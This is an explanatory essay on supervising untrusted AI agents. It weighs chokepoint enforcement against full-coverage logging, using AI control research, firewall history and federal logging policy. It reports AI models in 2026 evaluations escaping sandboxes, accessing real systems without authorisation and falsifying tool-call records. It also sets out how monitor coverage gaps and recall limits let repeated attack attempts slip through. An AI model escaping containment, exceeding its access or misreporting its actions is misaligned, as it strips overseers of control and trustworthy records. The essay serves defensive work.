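# Chokepoint monitoring and full-coverage observability for AI control

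## What the two approaches are and what they watch

Chokepoint monitoring and full-coverage observability are two approaches to supervising AI agents that an organisation does not fully trust. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a code repository. In chokepoint monitoring, the organisation forces all activity of some kind through a few points where it can inspect or stop it. In full-coverage observability, the organisation collects records from every path by which an agent can affect anything outside its task or send information there, and links them so that an investigator can reconstruct a whole course of action. Large AI developers do some of each, and the disagreement is over which deserves more effort and trust.

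The choice became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first restricted the paths available to its models. It paused its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored a more limited route for code execution. Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, also expanded its after-the-fact monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this monitoring now covers most internal use of its frontier agents.

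Both approaches belong to AI control, the measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. Control is a second line of defence behind the training meant to give a model good aims. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, a plan for Google DeepMind's internal safeguards, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) treat certain models as untrusted. They design safeguards as if every copy of such a model shared one hostile aim and coordinated with the others to reach it. They regard present models as neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned, but they plan for the worst case, as computer security does with attackers. To test a safeguard, researchers give an agent an ordinary main task and a secret harmful side task. Ferrao and Kumar (2026) explain in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* that a useful monitor must rate such agents as more suspicious than almost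 all honest ones.

### One action, from prompt to effect

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent's code runs. All of them use one model service, which runs the AI model. They install software from one internal package mirror (the company's own copy of public software packages), submit their work to one code repository and send their logs to one log store. By design, the sandboxes have no connection to the internet. Real deployments are similar but less tidy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic coding-agent deployment, pieced together from developers' public documents. That deployment has limits on outgoing traffic, sandboxes for at least some agents, automated monitoring that passes a minority of cases to people, and manual review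 before agent-written code is merged.

An agent is asked to speed up a slow data-loading routine, and it sets out to install a newer version of a compression library. The action begins at the model service. The scaffold, which is the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls, sends a prompt with the task, the code so far and the results of earlier commands, and the model returns text. The service can keep both the prompt and the returned text. Prompts are worth keeping because they will contain any document that misled the agent.

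A model's internal activity is the set of numbers it computes for each token, or fragment of text, between input and output. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI runs classifiers over this activity at every token the model produces. It is unclear how reliable such readings are because, as Phuong and colleagues point out, no strategically misaligned model exists yet to check them on.

The model also writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. Here it might note that the installed library is old and that a newer release is faster. Phuong and colleagues consider access to this text a major advantage over an employer watching for malicious staff, because the employer cannot read anyone's thoughts. They also plan for models that can reason without writing the reasoning down, which monitors would have to judge mainly by their behaviour.

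The answer ends in a tool call, a command to install the package. A monitor between the scaffold and the sandbox can read the exact command before it runs. But the command is only a request, and its effects appear as processes and files on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap with an agent that a malicious web page has turned from tidying code to planting a backdoor. The application's log records a successful "execute script" call and the system's log records a shell process writing to a file, but neither shows that the write goes against the agent's task.

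The transcript can also contradict the host's records. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents learned to falsify their tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what the agents had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed by METR and Redwood Research, the two AI safety organisations that investigated. Host records that the agent cannot alter can therefore provide information that the transcript lacks.

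The installer next opens a network connection to the mirror. Network records show the destination, time and volume of the traffic, and the mirror's log adds the package and its version. The mirror serves the request to an account, but if agents use the credentials of the employees who launched them, access logs cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. This is partly why Phuong and colleagues propose giving agents separate identities. Account records also support slower monitoring that builds a baseline of normal behaviour for each user and machine and flags departures from it.

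The repository comes last. The agent proposes a change that depends on the new library, a reviewer accepts it, and the code becomes part of the company's software. Merged code outlasts the sandbox, which may be gone within the hour, and other people and agents build on it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed code changes) separately from monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and from security monitoring.

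The eight observation points are model inputs and outputs, internal activity, chain of thought, tool calls, host, network, accounts and merged code. Some are much harder to watch than others. The first three are all at the model service, so one installation there covers all 1,000 agents, and the mirror and the repository are also single places. Host activity is spread across 1,000 places, and most of it is routine. A defender who wants few observation points will start with the shared services, but reconstructing everything that happened requires watching the hosts as well.

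The records also have to be joined. AgentSight, a tool built by Zheng and colleagues, captures both the agent's exchanges with its model and the events on the host. It links them by checking whether a process descends from the agent's own, whether it acted within a fraction of a second of the model's response, and whether its arguments repeat text from that response. The tool slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentLoupe* that this matching fails when an effect comes hours later or through a process that the agent did not start. Their own tool labels the files and connections an agent touches, so that a later event can still be traced to the exchange that caused it, and increases running time by up to 8%. They demonstrated it on two cases and have not measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost, so reliable joining has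 not yet been shown.

### Where to look, and what the watcher can do

Chokepoint monitoring depends on complete mediation, which means that every access is checked and nothing can bypass the check. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. At the mirror, every package request must pass the check, and sandboxes must have no other way to get software. Full-coverage observability depends on having telemetry (records of activity from models, tools, machines, networks and accounts) for every channel, and on those records linking together. Coverage is incomplete if even one channel goes unrecorded, just as mediation is incomplete if one path goes unchecked.

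The contrast between chokepoint monitoring and full-coverage observability mixes two separate decisions. One is whether to look at a few points or at all of them. The other is whether the watcher can stop the activity or only record it. All four combinations exist.

| | The watcher can stop the activity | The watcher only records it |
|---|---|---|
| A few points | Computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default (Anthropic). In the example, the mirror refuses packages outside an approved list. | After-the-fact monitoring of one coding tool (Anthropic). In the example, a monitor reads the model service's transcripts overnight. |
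| Everywhere | Internal services that verify each other's identity before they communicate (Anthropic). In the example, every service turns away callers it cannot identify. | Tracing of processes, files and connections on the host (Zheng and colleagues). In the example, all 1,000 hosts send such events to the log store. |

Arguments about the two approaches usually compare blocking at a few points with recording everywhere, and an objection to one combination often doesn't apply to the others. If a capable model breaks through the mirror, the approved list becomes useless, but host records stored out of the model's reach are still useful. Slow human review weakens any arrangement that only records, whether the records come from one service or from 1,000 machines. Anthropic conceded that its evaluations had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. In the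 July incidents, a third party had misconfigured that environment and left internet access open.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish stopping from recording, but call them control and oversight. Control acts before or during an operation and aims to prevent failure, while oversight works afterwards or at the level of policy and often aims to detect and repair failures. Their "control" is narrower than AI control, which includes both. They add that oversight prevents a failure only by triggering a control. A log of host events therefore can't prevent a failure until a person or program has the means to halt the agent.

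### Timing, coverage and recall

A blocking monitor judges an action before it takes effect and can stop it. Claude Code's auto mode and the auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already work this way. In both, as Ferrao and Kumar describe, a separate model approves or blocks actions in place of a human. Every check adds delay and expense. A false positive, which is a flag on harmless activity, forces the agent to find another approach, and repeated false positives halt the work until the user responds.

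An offline monitor reads records after the action has taken effect. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitoring model reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers decide what to do about them. This doesn't slow agents down, and it has the advantage of hindsight. Phuong and colleagues think recognising an attack in progress is much harder than recognising its result, and they want both kinds of monitor once models can cause severe harm. OpenAI similarly says that judging one action at a time is no longer enough for agents that run for days or weeks. For example, an agent might install a library and later propose a change that depends on it, and each action may look harmless on its own.

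Some arrangements fall in between. OpenAI now halts a flagged process unless its staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This rule limits how long harm can continue after an alert, but it cannot undo what the agent did before the halt.

Whatever its timing, a monitor can fail through low coverage or low recall, which need different fixes. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitor examines, and recall is the share of the harmful activity it examines that it flags. If a monitor reads a random share *c* of all actions and has recall *r*, a single harmful action has a chance of *c* × *r* of raising a flag. Phuong and colleagues calculate that with 25% random coverage, an attacker who makes more than 15 attempts has a 99% chance of having at least one monitored.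 With a recall of 50%, however, each attempt has only a 12.5% chance of raising a flag, and the chance of at least one flag in 16 attempts is about 88%. Even that figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which they will not be if the attempts resemble one another.

Real gaps in coverage are seldom random either. As Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic, yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the July incident. Ferrao and Kumar report that those monitors, had they been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A better monitor would not have helped without coverage of those evaluations. The company in the example could exempt a single agent and report 99.9% coverage while monitoring none of that agent's work.

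Recall figures also need careful interpretation. GovAI observes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions), but not how many of these attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some of the flags. It asks companies to publish the missing figure, the share of outputs they monitor, and the time between an attack and its detection.

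### Where the positions part

Both sides agree that a chokepoint is useful if it can't be bypassed, and that a record is useful if someone reads it in time. They disagree on four questions of fact.

- Does an enforcement point hold against a capable model? The more traffic a company sends through one mirror, the more it loses if a model gets past the mirror's checks, and the July incident involved exactly such a failure of isolation.
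- What passes through channels nobody watches? These include covert channels, paths that carry information although nobody designed them to carry any.
- How complete is monitoring in practice? Even the investigators of the July incident worked from partial records: Charnock and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, because of container resets and early terminations.
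- Do records lead to detection in time? A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress points out that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, until the company began to review its evaluation transcripts. Records that come too late to prevent harm can still serve the last of the three uses of oversight that Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, distinguish: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards.

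## The case for one enforcement point

The idea of a compulsory check on everything a program does dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's advice on how to do this safely. Existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users, but the panel worried about a legitimate user inside that barrier who could write and run arbitrary programs and might use them to take over the operating system. A company that gives an untrusted agent a shell and asks it to write code has much the same problem.

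The panel recommended a reference monitor that would check every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that every access go through the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery, so it must also be tamperproof and small.

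The HIS 635, a commercial system of the time, failed on all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that check switched off. Even if GCOS III is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

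The size condition follows from the limits of testing. The Air Force knew of "tiger teams" that tested systems by trying to break into them. A successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt proves very little because the team may have missed a flaw. Anderson noted that no known team had yet failed. Only a complete analysis can give positive assurance, and people can completely analyze only something small.

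By 1975 computer scientists had turned the condition that every access be checked into a general design principle, complete mediation. The check has to work during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and a system that remembers past approvals to save time has to drop them when permissions change. The system also needs a reliable way to tell who is making each request. Google now advises developers to have each agent sign its own changes to a database, which verifies the signature before accepting them. If agents don't have their own identities, a gate has to give each one the same permissions as the employee who launched it.

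Firewalls applied the same idea to networks. In *Firewall Gateways*, Cheswick and Bellovin (1994) describe a firewall as a set of filters that block some kinds of traffic, usually with a gateway machine that relays the services people still need. They wanted firewalls inside large companies as well as at the edge, partly because trust spreads. If machine A trusts machine B, and B trusts C, then A trusts C whether or not A's administrator knows it. A firewall between them stops trust from spreading this way.

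Most firewalls protect a network from outsiders. *Firewalls*, from the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161 security course, begins with a company that trusts all its employees and nobody else, so the simplest policy allows outbound connections and refuses inbound ones. An untrusted agent is a threat from inside the sandbox, so the enforcement point must mainly control egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox.

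### Why a single gate

One small component is easier to get right than a thousand large ones. Bellovin's lecture *Firewalls* (2006) argues that most software has bugs, so a firewall has fewer holes than an ordinary machine because it runs much less software. This advantage grows with the number of machines. In notes for the Berkeley course, Wagner (2017) gives the example of a company with 1,000 machines that each run five network services. The company must decide who may reach each of those 5,000 services.

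As a rough calculation, suppose an administrator has a 99.9% chance of configuring any one machine correctly, and that mistakes are independent. If 1,000 machines are configured separately, each mistake exposes only one machine, but the chance that all of them are right is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, so at least one is exposed about 63% of the time. A single gate configured with the same care is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but a mistake there exposes all 1,000 machines. The expected number of exposed machines is therefore one in both cases.

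On these figures, the gate is much better if exposing one machine is nearly as bad as exposing 1,000. That fits the worst case that Phuong and colleagues plan for, since coordinated copies of a model need only one way out. If agents mostly make separate, limited mistakes, the difference between the two arrangements is smaller. The gate still has an advantage because a company can check one component far more thoroughly than it can check 1,000.

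Some recent monitors for agents come close to Anderson's standard of verification. *Agenra* (2026) describes one that checks tool calls with a core written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. The proofs cover only whether the monitor applies its rules correctly, so they don't help if the company forgot to write a rule. And if a trusted directory returns the wrong address, a monitor that applies its rules correctly will still approve a message to the wrong person.

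Another argument is that an enforcement point can block attacks nobody has thought of. Cheswick and Bellovin worked on the principle that "all that is not expressly permitted is prohibited", which engineers now call default-deny. The administrator lists the permitted traffic, and a final rule blocks everything else. Mistakes are also easier to find. If the administrator leaves out something that people need, somebody complains the same day. If a list of forbidden traffic leaves out something dangerous, normal use may never reveal the omission.

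In the running example, 1,000 sandboxes form 499,500 pairs, and any pair could in principle exchange data. A single default rule blocks them all, but it doesn't protect against a badly written exception. Cheswick and Bellovin describe a rule meant to let staff send mail to the outside world. It looks obviously correct, but it is wrong because it relies on a label that outsiders choose.

A gate can also prevent harm that a log would only record. This matters most when nobody can reverse the effect. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor for everything that passes between an agent and its host, separates reversible effects from irreversible ones. The monitor can stage a change to stored data and discard it later, but it has to hold a message to an outside party before it is sent, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The monitor must also tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent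 will carry on as if the message had gone.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an attempted action and a completed one. Its example is a coding agent that reads a planted instruction to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. If package and repository policies block both steps, the agent may waste time, but nothing harmful reaches production. Where the gate is placed also matters. In another example, an agent reads customer records and drafts a reply. Requiring approval before sending limits where the reply can go, but the agent has already read the records by then, and they may leave by another permitted path. The case for a gate is therefore very strong for payments, messages and disclosures, while a log with an attentive reader does nearly as well for a code change that a reviewer can revert within the hour.

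Finally, if all traffic has to pass through the gate, an empty record there is evidence that nothing happened. Suppose that 10% of agents contact some outside system, and the gate records 90% of those contacts because the rest take another path. If agents choose their path without regard to whether it is recorded, an agent with an empty record has about a 1.1% chance of having made contact. If those making contact always choose the unrecorded path instead, the chance stays at 10%. The chance would be zero in either case if agents could not bypass the gate.

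Blocked actions are also informative. After its summer incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A single refused connection is weaker evidence of such behavior, because many ordinary installation scripts try to contact the internet without the agent telling them to.

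### The model service as a gate

Most defences for AI agents now enforce a fixed policy outside the model, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for agents that plan industrial maintenance. In CaMeL, one of the systems it reviews, the user's request determines which steps and data flows are legitimate, and a restricted interpreter carries them out. CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data. An unguarded agent would probably fail some of the other 23% too, so CaMeL's restrictions would account for only part of those failures.

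The policy sits outside the model because a model can't tell whether a piece of text has the authority it claims. The 2026 paper *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tests this with an agent that manages files. An external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and it allowed no deletion outside the agent's permitted scope in 1,350 sandbox trials. The monitor's checks follow fixed rules, so these results confirm that it works as designed but don't measure its strength against new attacks. Another 42 trials misdirected genuine authority, and in 31 of them files within the permitted scope were deleted.

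That last result reflects a limitation of any gate that checks actions against a list of permissions. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that detects a software subscription about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the payment limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

The model service is the obvious place to put a gate on a hosted model, because every token comes from servers the operator controls and no output can bypass them. The agent's code runs in a separate sandbox, so it would have to break into another system to alter the service. The gate covers all of the model's output only while the operator has the sole copy of the weights, the numbers that define the model, because anyone with another copy can run it without the gate. Staff can also create exceptions by accident. Anthropic is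 building controls on its internal model service so that employees can't unintentionally run agents with weaker safeguards than its new standard.

The service does much worse on size, because the classifiers that judge a model's text are neural networks, which nobody can analyse completely. A company can verify that every output passes through the classifier, but it can only estimate how well the classifier judges those outputs by measuring its recall.

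Default-deny is also hard to apply to text. Nobody can list every permitted sentence the way an administrator can list four permitted network destinations, so a text monitor has to look for signs of harm, which makes it more like a list of forbidden traffic. Default-deny is easier to apply to tool calls because a company can specify which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. The argument for a gate is therefore strongest for network connections, weaker for tool calls and weakest for free text.

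The model service also misses what happens between outputs. As OpenAI explains, the scaffold may run on a company's own machine and execute shell commands, browser actions and file operations, while the model provider processes only the data sent to it. Suppose the agent in the running example writes a script to test 40 versions of the data-loading routine overnight. The service handles the text of the script and then receives nothing for eight hours. Meanwhile, the script reads files, starts processes and chooses each step according to what it finds. If its behaviour depends on data that it loads at midnight, even a perfect reader could not predict that behaviour from the script alone.

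For the same reason, cutting off the model at the service prevents new tokens but leaves the script running, so a company that wants to stop an agent completely also needs a way to kill its processes on the host. The service also cannot observe results directly. It receives only what the scaffold reports, and the falsified tool calls in July showed that these reports can be wrong.

### Anthropic's one-connection rule

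In August 2026, Anthropic gave outside testers advice that is the clearest recent application of this argument. It recommended that cybersecurity evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's API, through which software sends prompts and receives answers, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also advised testers to verify this configuration before every evaluation. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and it follows them internally.

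If the keys are kept outside the sandbox, code inside it can't take a key and use it from somewhere else. Something outside the sandbox, such as a small relay, has to attach the key to each request. The relay is a good candidate for a reference monitor in Anderson's sense because its code can be short, it runs where the agent's code does not, and every call to the model has to go through it.

Anthropic does not assume the sandbox is secure, so it wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape. The test should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. By Anderson's reasoning a failed escape proves little, though the test is little trouble compared with discovering the weakness during one of several thousand evaluation runs. Anthropic also accepts that some evaluations need the internet. For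 those involving pre-release models, it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

This kind of rule suits a sandbox better than a modern office network. In his 2020 lecture *Firewalls*, Bellovin reused his slides from 1994 and then asked whether anyone still needed firewalls. In 1994, laptops were rare and few companies were linked to one another over the internet. A company today has far more connections to account for, but whoever builds a sandbox decides which connections it has and can limit it to one.

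### The running example under default-deny

If the company adopts the one-connection rule for all 1,000 sandboxes, software has to come preinstalled, and something outside each sandbox has to collect the finished code and the logs.

| Path from the sandbox | Under the rule | Work lost or moved |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Open, through a relay that holds the key | None |
| Internet | Closed, as before | Reading current documentation and testing against outside services |
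| Other sandboxes | Closed | Sharing partial results and stored builds |
| Package mirror | Closed | Installing any package or version that is not preinstalled |
| Code repository | Closed; an outside service collects finished changes | Seeing colleagues' changes during a task, so conflicts appear at the end |
| Log store | Closed; the host collects records from outside | Very little |

Three paths stay open in practice. Text passes to and from the model service, the finished change goes to the repository and the people who review it, and the sandbox shares a physical machine with other programs. The rule has reduced the number of places to inspect, but what passes through them can still be harmful. If a reviewer accepts a bad change, it leaves the sandbox just as it would over an open network connection.

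The drawback is that the agent can no longer fetch the newer version of the compression library. It can write a faster routine without the library or ask a person to add the new version to the preinstalled set. If each of the 1,000 agents needs one addition a week, and each addition takes a person ten minutes, the company needs about four full-time staff just to approve packages.

Firewalls cause similar losses. Cheswick and Bellovin listed lost services and inconvenience among the drawbacks of firewalls, and simple filters at the time handled file transfer and remote displays poorly because both needed incoming connections. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) similarly object that fixed restrictions ignore context and can make a versatile agent much less useful. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or block actions must lean towards either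 blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks.

One compromise is to reopen the mirror for an approved list of packages, so that the agent gets its library without waiting if the new version is on the list. This makes the mirror part of the gate, so by Anderson's reasoning it has to be tamperproof and small enough to verify. Software that fetches, stores and serves thousands of packages is rarely small, and the sandbox failures of 2026 make its soundness a practical concern.

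In return for these drawbacks, the agent can run almost any command inside the sandbox without human approval, because if the boundary holds, the worst it can do is spoil its own workspace and waste computing time. The Air Force panel expected a comparable benefit from secure sharing. It thought the Air Force could stop keeping separate machines for separate applications and clearing every user to the highest level, which might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40%. For a company with 1,000 agents, the rule is likely to be worth its drawbacks on tasks that need few outside resources, such as speeding up an existing routine with the libraries already installed, but not on tasks that consist mainly of finding and combining new software.

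## The case for recording everything

A gate can check only the traffic that reaches it. Engineers who want to record everything start from this limit and add that gates sometimes fail, so a defender who relies on gates alone may learn of an intrusion months late. Bellovin (1999), an advocate of firewalls, made the first point in *Distributed Firewalls*, arguing that a conventional firewall works only if everyone inside deserves trust and all outside traffic enters at known points. By 1999 neither condition held. Business partners had links into company networks, employees worked from home outside them, and firewalls without the keys could not read encrypted traffic. Traffic between two inside machines never crossed the firewall. *Implementing a Distributed Firewall*, by Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, concludes that a conventional firewall in effect trusts everyone on the protected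 side.

Bellovin proposed keeping one central policy but having every machine enforce it. In his email example, an ordinary firewall lets outsiders reach only the mail gateway, but any inside machine can connect to the mail software on any other. In a distributed firewall, each inside machine accepts mail connections only from the gateway, which it recognises by a cryptographic certificate. An intruder who takes over one machine then can't use a bug in the mail software to take over the rest. The receiving machine also has information that a firewall can only infer, such as whether an incoming packet answers a request the machine sent.

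This arrangement blocks traffic on every machine but does not necessarily record it, and Bellovin tentatively concluded that the design would make intrusions somewhat harder to detect. Each machine would have to identify suspicious probes and forward them to a central point, which might lose contact with some machines or fail under a coordinated attack. For users who change the policy on their own machines, he suggested signed policies or tamper-resistant network cards. An agent with full control of its sandbox resembles such a user, so the software that enforces rules and collects records has to run outside the sandbox.

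Twenty-one years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance along the same lines. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network and not to trust a machine just because it is inside. A policy decision point decides whether to allow each request for a resource and logs the decision. It can take into account the user's identity, the condition of the device and recent behaviour. If the request is allowed, a policy enforcement point opens the connection, monitors it and closes it when the permission ends.

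Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint can't enforce rules on anyone who has already passed it, so the trusted area behind it should be as small as possible. For an agent, the boarding area is everything it can reach after a single approval, which is a very large area if one login opens every repository the company owns.

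Zero trust therefore increases both the number of gates and the need for records. One of its principles is that an organisation should collect as much information as it can about its machines, network and communications, and use it to improve policy. A decision point can refuse a request because of unusual behaviour only if the usual behaviour has been recorded. To this extent gates and recording depend on each other, and the case for recording has to rest on intrusions that the gates allowed through.

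### Two intrusions that passed the checks

EINSTEIN is a US government system that watches traffic where the networks of civilian agencies meet the internet. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the company SolarWinds. The infected updates began going out in March, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then broke into nine federal agencies. EINSTEIN did not detect the intrusion. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign only in December, while investigating a theft from its own network. EINSTEIN relied largely on signatures of known attacks, and nobody had a signature for this one. The updates also carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so they passed the usual check on new software.

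This is strong evidence against a perimeter that searches for known attacks. It is weaker evidence against default-deny, because a rule that stopped Orion servers from opening connections to the internet could have cut the intruders off from their code. The government responded by collecting more. In May 2021, CISA's *NCPS Cloud Interface Reference Architecture* (2021) extended the programme that includes EINSTEIN to security data from agencies' cloud services. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian agencies defend their networks.)

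In 2023, intruders got into Microsoft Exchange Online, a hosted email service, by passing its login check. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group linked to China had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key let the group forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for company and government accounts too. In May and June 2023 the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

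The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. On June 15 its security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail systems, and on June 16 they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a mailbox access log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it was also a victim.

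A check on tokens could have caught this intrusion only if someone had already found the flaw. A record of what the accounts did after login was enough to catch it, so the case is about as good an argument for inside telemetry as any publicly known. But detecting the intrusion did not stop it. According to the Board's timeline, the intruders accessed six more State Department accounts between June 21 and 24, after the department had raised the alarm. Their access ended only when Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24.

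Other records were missing. Microsoft used logs normally kept for 30 days to date the start of the intrusion to May 15, and the Board heard that it might therefore have begun earlier. Microsoft also drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months later it still did not know which was right. The Board recommended that cloud providers give every customer a basic set of audit logs at no extra charge.

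### What completeness costs

The US government has already tried to make its agencies record nearly everything. In August 2021 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), citing the SolarWinds incident as one reason. The memo ranked logs by how useful they are for detecting threats and gave agencies one year to collect the most critical logs, 18 months to add the intermediate ones and two years to collect them all. The required data included event logs, DNS lookups, email attachments, database queries, scripts and copies of network packets. For the final stage, agencies also had to monitor the behaviour of every account, whether a person or a program used it.

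Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) gives the retention periods as at least 30 months for event logs and 72 hours for full packet captures. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, divides the 30 months into 12 in fast storage and 18 in slower, cheaper storage. Some security experts doubted that the packet captures were worth their cost. The files are very large and less useful when the traffic is encrypted, and an agency is unlikely to discover a breach within 72 hours.

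Most agencies missed the August 2023 deadline. In *Cybersecurity* (December 2023), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only three of the 23 civilian agencies it checked had reached the top level. Three more were at the basic level, and the other 17 had not fully met even the requirements for the most critical logs. The agencies blamed staff shortages, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information. The three at the top level were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that their agencies had begun before the memo.

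GAO later counted recommendations instead of levels. It had told 19 agencies to implement the logging rules fully, and in May 2026 all 19 recommendations were still open. The State Department, one of the 19, was still short of the standard when it caught the Exchange intrusion. It succeeded because it had one relevant log and had written a good rule for it. Critics of full coverage can fairly say that a few well-chosen logs provide most of the benefit. Supporters can reply that nobody knew in advance which log would matter, and that Microsoft still can't explain how its key was stolen because the records it needed don't exist.

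The White House abandoned the attempt on May 22, 2026, when Vought (2026) rescinded the 2021 memo in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. He credited the earlier memo with improving agencies' basic capabilities but objected to keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", which most agencies had found neither feasible nor cost-effective. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies needed new tools with AI and machine learning to make sense of so much data.

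| | 2021 memo | 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs ready for immediate search | 12 months | 6 months |
| Event logs kept in total | 30 months | 12 months |
| Full packet captures | 72 hours | No minimum stated |
| Logging required at the "Advanced" level | All required logs | Required logs for 90% of inventoried machines and software |

In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), the policy analyst Nick Leiserson criticized the new memo for cancelling the old rules immediately, when the guidance needed to apply the new ones was at least 90 days away. He expected agencies to stop budgeting for logs in the meantime.

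The new percentages also allow larger gaps than they appear to. At the "Advanced" level, an agency must list at least 90% of its machines and software in an inventory and have the required logs for at least 90% of what is listed. An agency that only just qualifies therefore has logs for 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of what it owns. At the highest level, where both figures are 95%, the minimum is about 90%. After five years of effort, the official targets still allow agencies to lack the required logs for between a tenth and a fifth of their machines and software.

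Logs also need to be usable in an incident. CISA published the missing logging guidance in August 2026, and Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) summarises it. A log can be useless if it arrives late, lacks details, has unreliable timestamps or has been reduced to a summary. CISA wants agencies to treat anything an AI system produces from logs as derived data and to preserve its link to the original record.

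CISA also warns that an intruder who compromises the logging system can blind defenders and corrupt the evidence, and that badly designed central storage can become a "fragile chokepoint". The running example has only one log store, so full coverage there also depends on an enforcement point. Young's memo asked for suitable protections, including copies on media that nobody can rewrite, regular integrity checks and an alert whenever logging stops unexpectedly. These protections matter more when agents may falsify their own tool calls.

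### Joining the records

Records from different layers are hard to combine because each layer uses different identifiers. The model service numbers its requests, the host numbers its processes, the network log lists addresses and the repository lists accounts. Young's memo therefore called for each log entry to include a timestamp to the millisecond, a device identifier, a session number and, where possible, a unique event identifier.

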